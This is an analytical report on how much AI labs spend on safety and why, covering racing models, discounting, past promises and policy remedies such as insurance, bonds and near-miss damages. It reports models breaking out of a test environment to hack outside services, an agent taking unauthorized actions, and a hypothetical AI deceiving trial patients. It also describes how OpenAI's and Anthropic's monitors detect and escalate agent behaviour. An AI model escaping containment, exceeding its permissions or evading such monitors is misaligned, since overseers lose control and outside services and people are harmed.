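Safety spending can grow quickly even if it remains a small share of the total. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so $1.75 billion is about four times that year's total. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and safety spending would grow just as fast if its share stayed constant. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the danger grows.

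### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the new system works.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30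 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the inference it monitors (running a model rather than updating it). The overhead varies a lot from one kind of work to another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, so even a small part of its work takes a lot of chips. If the monitored work took a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would add 2 percent to the total. OpenAI has not said what share the monitored work takes, so its 20 percent cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent.

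OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra computing its new safety monitoring requires (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Its shareholders therefore bear the cost, at least at first.

Monitoring also differs from a research budget in how a company can cut it. Its cost grows automatically with the amount of work monitored, so executives can lower it only by monitoring less work or using cheaper detectors. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the models its own staff used and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, but not every run in which a model had access to tools.

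### Accounts without a line for safety

Company accounts rarely help outsiders estimate safety spending. Epoch AI has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, but none of these categories separates safety work from other work. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not even separate out staff costs.

Even total spending is hard to establish for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab. Epoch AI points out that both use chips from their parent companies' fleets, which also run search engines, advertising and social networks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, which bill them for it. If DeepMind published the share it spends on safety, we would learn little unless Google also disclosed how much computing power the lab uses.

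### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", over the next four years. It did not say how much that was or how much the team would get each year.

OpenAI's Superalignment team seems never to have received the 20 percent of computing power it was promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI continued to do safety research in other teams,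 so we can't infer the company's total safety spending from this team's allocation.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year. If its computing power has grown at the same rate, it was 27 times as large in mid-2026 as in mid-2023, and the promised amount would be less than 1 percent of the total. Any lab that promises a share of its current computing power is promising a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as the lab grows.

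Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time, and it did not set a safety budget. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A headline from the AI Now Institute, a research group, attributes the change to competition with other labs.

A promise to pause costs a company nothing until the company has to keep it, and then it may cost more than every other safeguard combined. Dropping the promise would not have changed Anthropic's 6 percent. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's formal commitments were a good guide to what the company later did. Anthropic has paused since then without being bound to. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), and in November it held back the general release of new advanced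 models. OpenAI made a firm promise and apparently didn't keep it.

### Did the August pause follow an incident or a forecast?

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said it acted because of the Hugging Face breach and because, after test results from August 7, it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra played no part in the breach, according to an Axios report that Constantin cites.

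Astra had not attacked anyone when the tests showed what it might be able to do, so the results are closer to a forecast than to an incident. In response, OpenAI monitored all use of the model with tools and kept many Astra experiments paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The company therefore spent money to prevent a harm that had not happened.

But the breach came first and prompted the most abrupt measures. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Over the following weeks it isolated risky work from the rest of its network, removed shared services that an intruder might exploit and reduced programs' standing access to its systems. OpenAI could have taken these familiar security precautions before the breach. It says they caused "great cost and delays to frontier research",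 which may be why it hadn't taken them earlier.

Anthropic's pause also came after incidents, and Nolan links it to two that became public in late July. In one of them, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. In mid-August, Constantin was still reporting that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

Spending rose so suddenly because OpenAI's estimate of the danger changed, and perhaps also its estimate of what an accident would cost it in lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Discount rates cannot explain the rise, since companies typically leave theirs unchanged for years and nothing suggests that OpenAI became more patient between June and August.

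Discounting could still help explain why OpenAI spent less beforehand. Suppose its managers had thought such a breach was five years away and discounted at 25 percent a year. A safeguard that would save $200 million at that point would have been worth only $66 million to them. Once the breach showed the danger was already present, the same safeguard would have been worth the full $200 million, with no change in the discount rate. We would need to know what dates and probabilities the managers had in mind before July to say whether this happened.

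The pause itself was probably cheap for a company of this size, because only part of its training stopped and it could use some of the idle chips for other work. A late release would cost more. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work, so Astra models were delayed by a few months at most.

The August pause therefore shows that a lab will accept a short delay when the danger is recent and obvious. It is much weaker evidence of how a lab would respond to a harm that is years away, when no incident would change managers' estimates in time.

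### Should labs spend a third of their research budgets on safety?

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted safety funding to be comparable to funding for making AI more capable, and pointed out that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. They did not derive the one-third figure from an estimate of costs and benefits.

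Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of computing power, while the proposed third is a share of the whole budget. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Suppose a lab spends 80 percent of its research budget on computing and 20 percent on staff. If safety took 6 percent of the computing and 40 percent of the staff, it would take about 13 percent of the budget, which is more than twice its share of computing but still well short of a third.

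If a lab reached a third by using more computing power, the benefit might also be proportionally smaller than the increase in computing. Under the diminishing returns Gan assumes, a lab that raised its safety computing from 6 percent to a third would learn only about two thirds faster.

It is also hard to decide what counts as safety work. For example, OpenAI is training its models not to cheat on tasks, such as by scoring well without doing them. This makes the models both safer and more useful to customers. Anthropic leaves such mixed work out of its safety share. If pure safety work takes 6 percent of a lab's research computing and mixed work takes another 10 percent, the lab could report its safety share as either 6 or 16 percent.

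Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that governments or labs could use to limit research on making AI more capable. They expect companies to redescribe their work to escape the limit, so they prefer to count borderline work as capability research. Counting this way would give a low estimate of safety spending, whereas a lab trying to impress customers or regulators would have reason to produce a high one.

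Auditors could catch some relabelling. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record every job run on their chips, including its purpose and how much computing it used. They think that with extra checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. That might be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research. But if the 6 percent refers to a lab's total computing power, the error would be as large as the share typically used for safety.

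Even an accurate figure for the share of spending that goes to safety would not show how much danger the money had removed. Anthropic's figures on its AI agents come a little closer to showing this. In August 2026 its real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about 1 in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human reviewer. The monitoring has some effect, but a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To tell which, the lab would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor caught.

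### Would 1 percent of GDP be justified?

Another approach is to ask how much it would be worth spending to reduce the danger, whoever pays. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025), a preliminary draft by a Stanford economist, concludes that the best amount is at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the scenarios considered. This holds even if future generations are given no weight.

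The basic argument is that, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, people should be willing to spend around 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it, provided the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he concedes there is little evidence that this was the right amount.

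To allow for how well the money works, Jones uses the formula

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that people should spend on reducing the risk, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With average consumption of $56,000, a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for η and 1 percent for δ, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

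The full model makes the effect of spending explicit:

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and n is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable risk. In the main scenario, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, any catastrophe comes after ten years, and people discount the future at about 1 percent a year. Jones finds that they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for those ten years, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large.

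These answers appear much too high for the risks assumed. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of GDP, more than twice the 0.6 of a year's GDP at which Jones values removing all the removable risk. The January 2025 draft seems to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

With all ten years of cost included, a 1 percent risk would justify no spending in the main scenario, because the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Most of the other scenarios would justify none either, because Jones deliberately uses a conservative range of initial risks, from 0 to 2 percent. He adds that higher risks would substantially increase the best amount to spend. The table shows the corrected results for larger risks and higher discount rates, with everything else as in the main scenario.

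| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending at a 1% discount rate | At 8% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.9% | nothing |
| 10% | 15.8% of GDP | 8.6% | 1.6% |

The case for spending at least 1 percent of GDP therefore depends on the risk being above that starting range. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, 5 to 10 percent, are high enough to support it. How well the spending would work is even less certain, because nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove.

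One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about seven times what Anthropic spends on all its computing, so spending on this scale would have to go far beyond the labs. Governments would have to pay for much of it, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines or protecting power grids better. The calculation is a poor guide to what any one lab should spend, but it suggests that a few billion dollars a year for safety research is a small amount to spend against a 5 or 10 percent risk.

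Discounting makes a large difference because the harm is ten years away. With a 10 percent risk, discounting at 15 percent, as companies often do, would cut the best amount to spend on safety by about nine tenths. Giving less weight to other people's lives can matter even more. At the same risk and a discount rate of only 1 percent, a decision-maker who counted less than about a quarter of the value of the lives at stake would spend nothing.

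## How much of the shortfall comes from competition rather than discounting?

When a lab delays a model for more testing, it puts off its profits and lets its rivals get ahead. An outsider can't easily tell whether a lab that won't delay is impatient for profits or afraid of falling behind. Gan separates the two motives in a model of three labs racing through the 18-month AI takeoff described earlier, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

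Each lab in the model chooses only its speed, meaning the share of its computing power that it spends on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and serving customers takes the rest. The labs compete for a commercial prize, such as market leadership, and a lab is more likely to win it if it reaches the end of the takeoff earlier. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all three labs.

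### What a month of delay costs a lab

Suppose each lab is worth $1 trillion. In Gan's baseline, half of that is value the lab keeps whoever wins, and the other half is a one-in-three chance of a $1.5 trillion prize. If a lab finishes a month after its rivals, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which costs it about $25 billion. Its profits also come a month later, which costs another $2.5 billion at the model's discount rate of 3 percent a year.

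The lab should therefore accept the delay only if the extra month reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by at least $27.5 billion, or 2.75 percent of its value. Each lab causes only a third of the total danger, so slowing down alone does a third as much good as slowing down together. The lab will wait only if a month's delay by all three would lower the hazard by three times 2.75 percent. The general condition is:

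V > N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is how much the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff) falls if every lab delays one more month. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. κ measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

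With these numbers, V has to exceed 8.3 percent a month. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that, ignoring the harm to rivals for 0.50, and discounting for 0.25.

If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximized their combined profit, only the 0.25 would remain. One of them would win the prize however slowly they all went, and the rule would include the harm to all three. The takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. The rule would still leave out the harm to everyone else and what customers would gain from having better models sooner.

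### Removing one cause at a time

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on what else changes first. If the labs awarded the prize by lottery, so that speed no longer helped to win it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. That is 91 percent of the improvement the common rule would bring. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger its research creates, including the danger to its rivals, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent with the contest still in place. Ending the contest afterwards would then account for only 39 percent of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

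The share of the shortfall attributed to each cause depends on the order in which we consider them, because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives every reason for speed three times the weight it should have relative to that danger, and competition is by far its biggest reason for speed.

Competition also accounts for less of the shortfall if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, competition's share is 69 percent in the first order and 20 percent in the second, averaging 44 percent.

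Nobody has measured how strongly an early arrival helps a lab win. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets κ, the strength of this advantage, so that the model produces that speed. The estimated effect of competition is therefore whatever speed discounting and ignored harm cannot explain.

### What if labs discount at 15 percent?

The 3 percent discount rate is also an assumption, and it is far below the roughly 15 percent that surveyed companies use. Gan tests how sensitive the results are to the length of the takeoff, the starting risk, the size of the prize and the number of labs, among other things, but reports no result for a higher discount rate. The table gives our recalculation from Gan's formula. The labs race at the same speed in every row, so the parts always add up to about 8.3 points.

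| Yearly discount rate | Discounting | Ignored harm to rivals | Left for the contest to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Gan's assumption) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| 8% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6.3 |
| 15% | 1.25 | 2.50 | 4.5 |
| 31% | 2.58 | 5.17 | 0.5 |

At a 15 percent discount rate, discounting and ignored harm together account for nearly half of the total. At the 31 percent that venture capitalists require, they account for almost all of it. A high rate is also easier to defend here than for a safeguard, because the lab is discounting a risky prize.

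The next table, also our own calculation, shows how this affects the risk. It starts with three labs that discount at 15 percent and race at Gan's assumed speed, then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| The labs discount at 3% | 27 months | 55% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 32 months | 42% |
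| Each lab counts the harm to its rivals | 37 months | 33% |
| The labs follow a common rule | 48 months | 17% |
| The labs follow a common rule and discount at 3% | 69 months | 6% |

Discounting now matters a good deal. Lowering the discount rate to 3 percent cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, while ending the contest cuts it by 33. Of the improvement that a common rule would bring at a 15 percent discount rate, ending the contest accounts for 57 percent if done first and just over a quarter if done second. Competition still speeds up the race more than discounting does, but the gap is much narrower than the 91 percent figure suggests.

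These results assume that the contest is weaker than Gan thought, because discounting explains part of the shortfall. If the contest is as strong as in the baseline and the labs also discount at 15 percent, V would have to exceed 11.3 percent a month. The labs would then use all the computing power they could for capability research, but the risk would rise only from 75 to 81 percent, because strong competition leaves little room for discounting to increase it.

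Discounting looks more important when the danger is smaller. In the 25 percent case, a month of delay at the racing speed lowers the hazard by only 1.7 percent. A discount rate of about 7 percent a year, together with the harm the labs ignore, would be enough to make them race that fast. At a rate of 15 percent, they would move that fast even with no prize to win.

In this model, however, discounting makes impatient labs go faster because they want to reach the profits sooner. Any catastrophe would come before the profits, so the effect does not come from labs giving less weight to a distant harm.

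### Safer research, faster racing

Delay is the only safeguard a lab can choose in the model, so the model cannot show whether competition makes labs spend less on testing or monitoring. It does suggest that competition reduces the benefit of such spending, because labs speed up when the danger falls.

Suppose safety research became 25 percent more productive. If labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each lab would raise the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. If every lab instead had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, racing labs would still run a 54 percent risk, compared with 4 percent for labs that followed a common rule with the same safety share.

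One cautious lab cannot achieve much alone. If it slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three labs follow the rule. The safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 lets each company set its own pace, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

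A race also requires labs to keep some findings secret. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and each would want to move at the pace the common rule sets. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, so they can still compete for a head start.

### Does adding competitors make it worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms choosing how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, competition directly lowers spending on safeguards because adding firms to the race shifts more of the industry's resources to speed. That shift raises the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe.

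Gan finds that competition can also make labs move faster. Two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four would spend 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. Here Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given speed. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

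According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. An executive can therefore publicly fear AI and still build it as fast as possible without being a hypocrite or heavily discounting the future. Firms also have a selfish reason to support regulation, because a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure to cut corners.

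Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe only when there are few enough firms that they still expect to gain from AGI. In that case, they put enough of the extra money into safety to reduce the risk.

The two models differ on whether one firm's restraint leads its rivals to show restraint too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and more safely, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals barely respond to a small act of restraint at the baseline settings, and they would speed up if the prize were less valuable relative to the rest of their business.

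### When rivals can hold each other back

Labs that watch each other closely may be able to slow down without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is no danger while capability does not exceed the level that this knowledge can make safe. If either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

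Let g be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm that keeps pace with safety moves at 1 − g below its top speed. Its profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow down, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival pulls ahead.

If the hazard of racing is smaller than the cost of slowing down together, the firms race. If it is larger than the cost of slowing down alone, an all-out race cannot last, because either firm would do better to slow down. If the hazard falls between these two costs, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

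In one of the paper's examples, slowing down together costs 0.5, slowing down alone costs 1, and the hazard is 0.9. By the paper's formulas, two firms that start level are worth 16 percent more if both slow down than if both race, but neither can bring about mutual restraint alone. A leader that briefly slows while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

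A higher discount rate makes mutual restraint harder to sustain if the danger keeps growing as capability outruns safety. Impatient firms give less weight to the worst danger because it comes last. If the danger is the same no matter how far capability is ahead of safety, the discount rate does not affect which outcomes are possible. In the example, where the danger grows, we calculate that halving the discount rate would rule out an all-out race, and tripling it would rule out lasting restraint. Discounting can therefore determine whether competitors race at all. Gan's model does not allow for this because each lab picks one speed and keeps to it.

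A firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so the incentive to cheat also grows with how long progress stays hidden. Frontier labs can hide progress this way because they use their newest models internally before releasing them.

### When impatience slows the race

Discounting does not always make companies rush. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), each of two firms can launch a possibly unsafe model now or test it first and launch later. The firm that launches first keeps a larger share of the market if its model proves safe.

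Suppose two firms compete in a market where a safe model earns $1 billion in total in each of two periods, while an unsafe one costs its maker $1 billion at launch. If a model has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, launching it now loses an average of $40 million in the first period. A perfect test would reveal whether the model is unsafe, so the two firms together would do best to wait for the result.

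But if one firm launches first and both models turn out safe, it keeps 70 percent of the later market instead of half. If the chance that both are safe is about 36 percent, this advantage is worth $71 million, which is more than the $40 million loss. Both firms therefore launch untested models, in the race to the bottom that critics of AI competition fear.

The $71 million advantage comes in the second period, so discounting shrinks it. If that period is five years away and the firms discount at 15 percent a year, the advantage is worth about $35 million today, and each firm launches early only if it expects the other to. If the period is ten years away, the advantage is worth about $18 million today, and both firms wait.

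Discounting speeds up Gan's labs because they earn nothing until they finish the race, but it slows these firms because they lose money now to win customers later. A real lab faces both situations, so investors' willingness to accept years of losses for market share may encourage early releases.

Choi and colleagues also find that competition can make firms launch later than is best even for the firms themselves. If tests reveal little and the two firms' models are alike, each firm would like its rival to launch first and discover the dangers. Their analysis leaves out spending on safety and covers only when firms release their models.

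### When customers reward safety

Competition can also push companies to spend more on safeguards, because an unsafe product loses customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each mistake costs the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the agencies and the provider can reduce mistakes by collecting more data for safety training.

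An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals. Suppose five agencies offer fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, an agency gains about 2.3 times as much from a small safety improvement as the five gain together, because the difference comes out of its rivals' profits. If the cost of mistakes falls in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, each agency ends up with about 53 percent more data than would maximize the industry's profit.

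The desire to take rivals' business raises safety spending in Tsoy's model and lowers it in the racing models, because it pushes companies towards whatever wins customers. A lab that harms its own customers will probably lose sales within months, so discounting can do little to weaken its incentive to protect them.

Competition raises safety spending only up to a point, because each additional agency leaves less profit for the others and so less reason to invest. The 53 percent is measured against the spending that would be best for the agencies' profits, which is a low standard. If we also count the benefits to their customers, the five agencies in the example invest about 3 percent too little.

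The frontier lab is in a weaker position than the agencies. In Tsoy's model, the lab is the provider, which does not pay for accidents and gains from safety only by charging higher fees for a safer model. It has to bargain over those fees, so the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and 100 of its general-purpose examples help the agencies as much as 10 of their own. As long as the agencies still do some safety work themselves, the provider collects only a quarter as much data as would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies would pay for more data as a group, but each negotiates its own fee.

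Tsoy's provider also has no competitors. If several labs offered similar models, customers could choose the safest, which might strengthen the incentive to invest in safety, or the newest, which might bring back the race to release models first.

The model covers frequent, minor failures and leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency soon learns whether a chatbot misleads its customers, but it cannot tell whether the lab has lowered the chance of a disaster from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. It also has little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only strangers. Customers can therefore make labs spend heavily on reliability, while competition still leads the labs to spend too little on preventing harms that customers can't detect and that fall on other people.

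## Which measures would make companies count future harms?

Customers pay little for safeguards that protect strangers, so pressure on labs to buy them would mostly have to come from governments. By law, governments can change when a lab pays for a harm, how much it pays and which of its managers lose money. They can also directly set the lab's spending on safety. They can hardly order a lab to use a lower discount rate, because no outsider knows which rate it uses.

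| Measure | Cause it acts on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and compulsory insurance | Bankruptcy and late payment | The company pays before any harm occurs |
| Damages for near misses | Late payment, and harms too large to pay for | A small early accident brings a large penalty |
| Deferred pay | Short-termism | Managers lose money if trouble appears later |
| Minimum safety shares | Any cause of low spending | The government sets the amount |
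| Limits on capability research | Competition | All labs slow down together |

### Bonds for oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its owner must plug it with cement, or it may leak into groundwater. If the owner has gone bankrupt by then, the state has to pay. Texas used to let most operators pay a small yearly fee instead of guaranteeing the money. A 2001 law required all of them to post a bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

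Most operators buy such a bond from a surety company, which pays the state if the operator doesn't. The surety charges a higher yearly premium to operators that look likely to fail, or refuses them. An operator with a bad record therefore pays for its risk immediately, even if its wells will not need plugging for 20 years.

The economist Judson Boomhower measured the effects in a 2019 paper in the *American Economic Review*. About 6 percent of operators left the industry at once. They were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records, and larger companies took over many of their wells. Among the smallest 80 percent of the companies that stayed, oil production fell by about 4 percent on average, which suggests that the chance to escape cleanup costs had worked like a subsidy. Operators also abandoned fewer wells and polluted less groundwater.

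The bonds achieved this even though a company with 100 wells had to guarantee only $2,500 a well, when plugging one can cost tens of thousands of dollars. So a guarantee can evidently change behaviour without covering the whole harm. But regulators know roughly what it costs to plug a well, whereas nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would cost.

A cash deposit would remove the bankruptcy problem up to the amount deposited, but only part of the effect of delay. Suppose a lab deposits $1 billion when it releases a model, and loses the deposit plus 4 percent yearly interest if the model causes a disaster. At a 15 percent discount rate, losing that money in ten years would cost the lab $366 million in present value, compared with $247 million for an ordinary $1 billion fine. To remove the effect of delay entirely, a measure has to save the lab money as soon as it installs a safeguard, as a lower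 insurance premium would.

### Compulsory insurance

The American nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute to a pool that raises the total to about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate. But the law also caps the industry's liability at that total, so owners have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it.

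Insurers could not currently sell AI labs enough cover to make a similar law work. The specialist policies described earlier cover at most $50 million per customer, so a law that required $10 billion of cover would in effect ban frontier models until someone offered that much.

In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed that the government sell insurance against AI catastrophes. Every developer would have to buy it, at a fee based on the danger its models posed. The government would estimate that danger by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. The fees could also help fund safety research. A developer would pay this year for a catastrophe that might happen in ten years, and it could not escape the fee by going bankrupt later.

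The fee would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the fair fee is $500 million, but at 1 in 100,000 it is $50 million. A fee that is too high could stop useful products, while one that is too low would encourage dangerous ones. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI much safer, because they think cyber insurers have done little to improve their customers' security.

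### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives patients into taking part, and some suffer lasting injuries. The patients can sue for those injuries, but the incident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people and could have done far more damage elsewhere. The extra damages would make the developer pay for taking that larger risk.

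Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage in ten years. The expected damage is $500 million, but a lab worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. Discounted at 15 percent a year, that is $25 million today. Now suppose the model also has a 5 percent chance of a near miss within a year, and a court would then order the lab to pay $10 billion. The expected penalty is $500 million, which is $435 million today. The lab could afford the penalty, and the risk of it gives the lab about 17 times as much financial reason to make the model safe as the risk of the catastrophe does.

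Large awards for near misses reduce catastrophic risk only if whatever prevents the near miss also prevents the catastrophe. A lab might train its model never to deceive patients but leave the model just as likely to deceive people in other settings. Weil would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would most reduce the catastrophic risk. Judges and juries would have to decide which accidents those are, and they would face the same disagreement over probabilities as an insurer. Large awards would also give labs a reason to hide near misses, so the plan would need strict incident reporting.

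American law is another obstacle to Weil's plan. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that these damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If the patients received $10 million in compensation, a $10 billion punitive award would be a thousand times as much. The plan would probably need new legislation, and even then it might face a constitutional challenge.

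Others want less liability. Dean Ball, who went on to advise the Trump White House on AI, proposed in 2025 that private bodies licensed by the government should certify labs' safety practices. Certification would protect labs from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give labs clearer rules than a series of jury verdicts, but they would lose less from misuse, and their safety spending would depend on how strict the certifiers were.

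### Holding back executives' pay

In Stein's model, managers cut useful spending because they will soon sell some of their shares, so a rule that stopped them selling would remove that incentive. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in 2017 that companies increased investment more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares were about to become sellable.

This worry applies in practice to AI labs, which have let staff sell shares while the companies are still private. Current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion worth in October 2025.

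Bankers' pay became a test of this idea after the financial crisis. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008, before the banks collapsed, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion. Britain later required banks to hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for up to seven years and let the banks reclaim money already paid. In 2025 regulators shortened this period to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff.

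However, making managers hold shares for longer does not reliably make a company safer. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price did no better in the 2008 financial crisis, and may have done worse. These executives lost tens of millions of dollars on average, so they presumably hadn't foreseen the danger. Shareholders also profit from risks that usually succeed, even if other people bear the losses when they fail.

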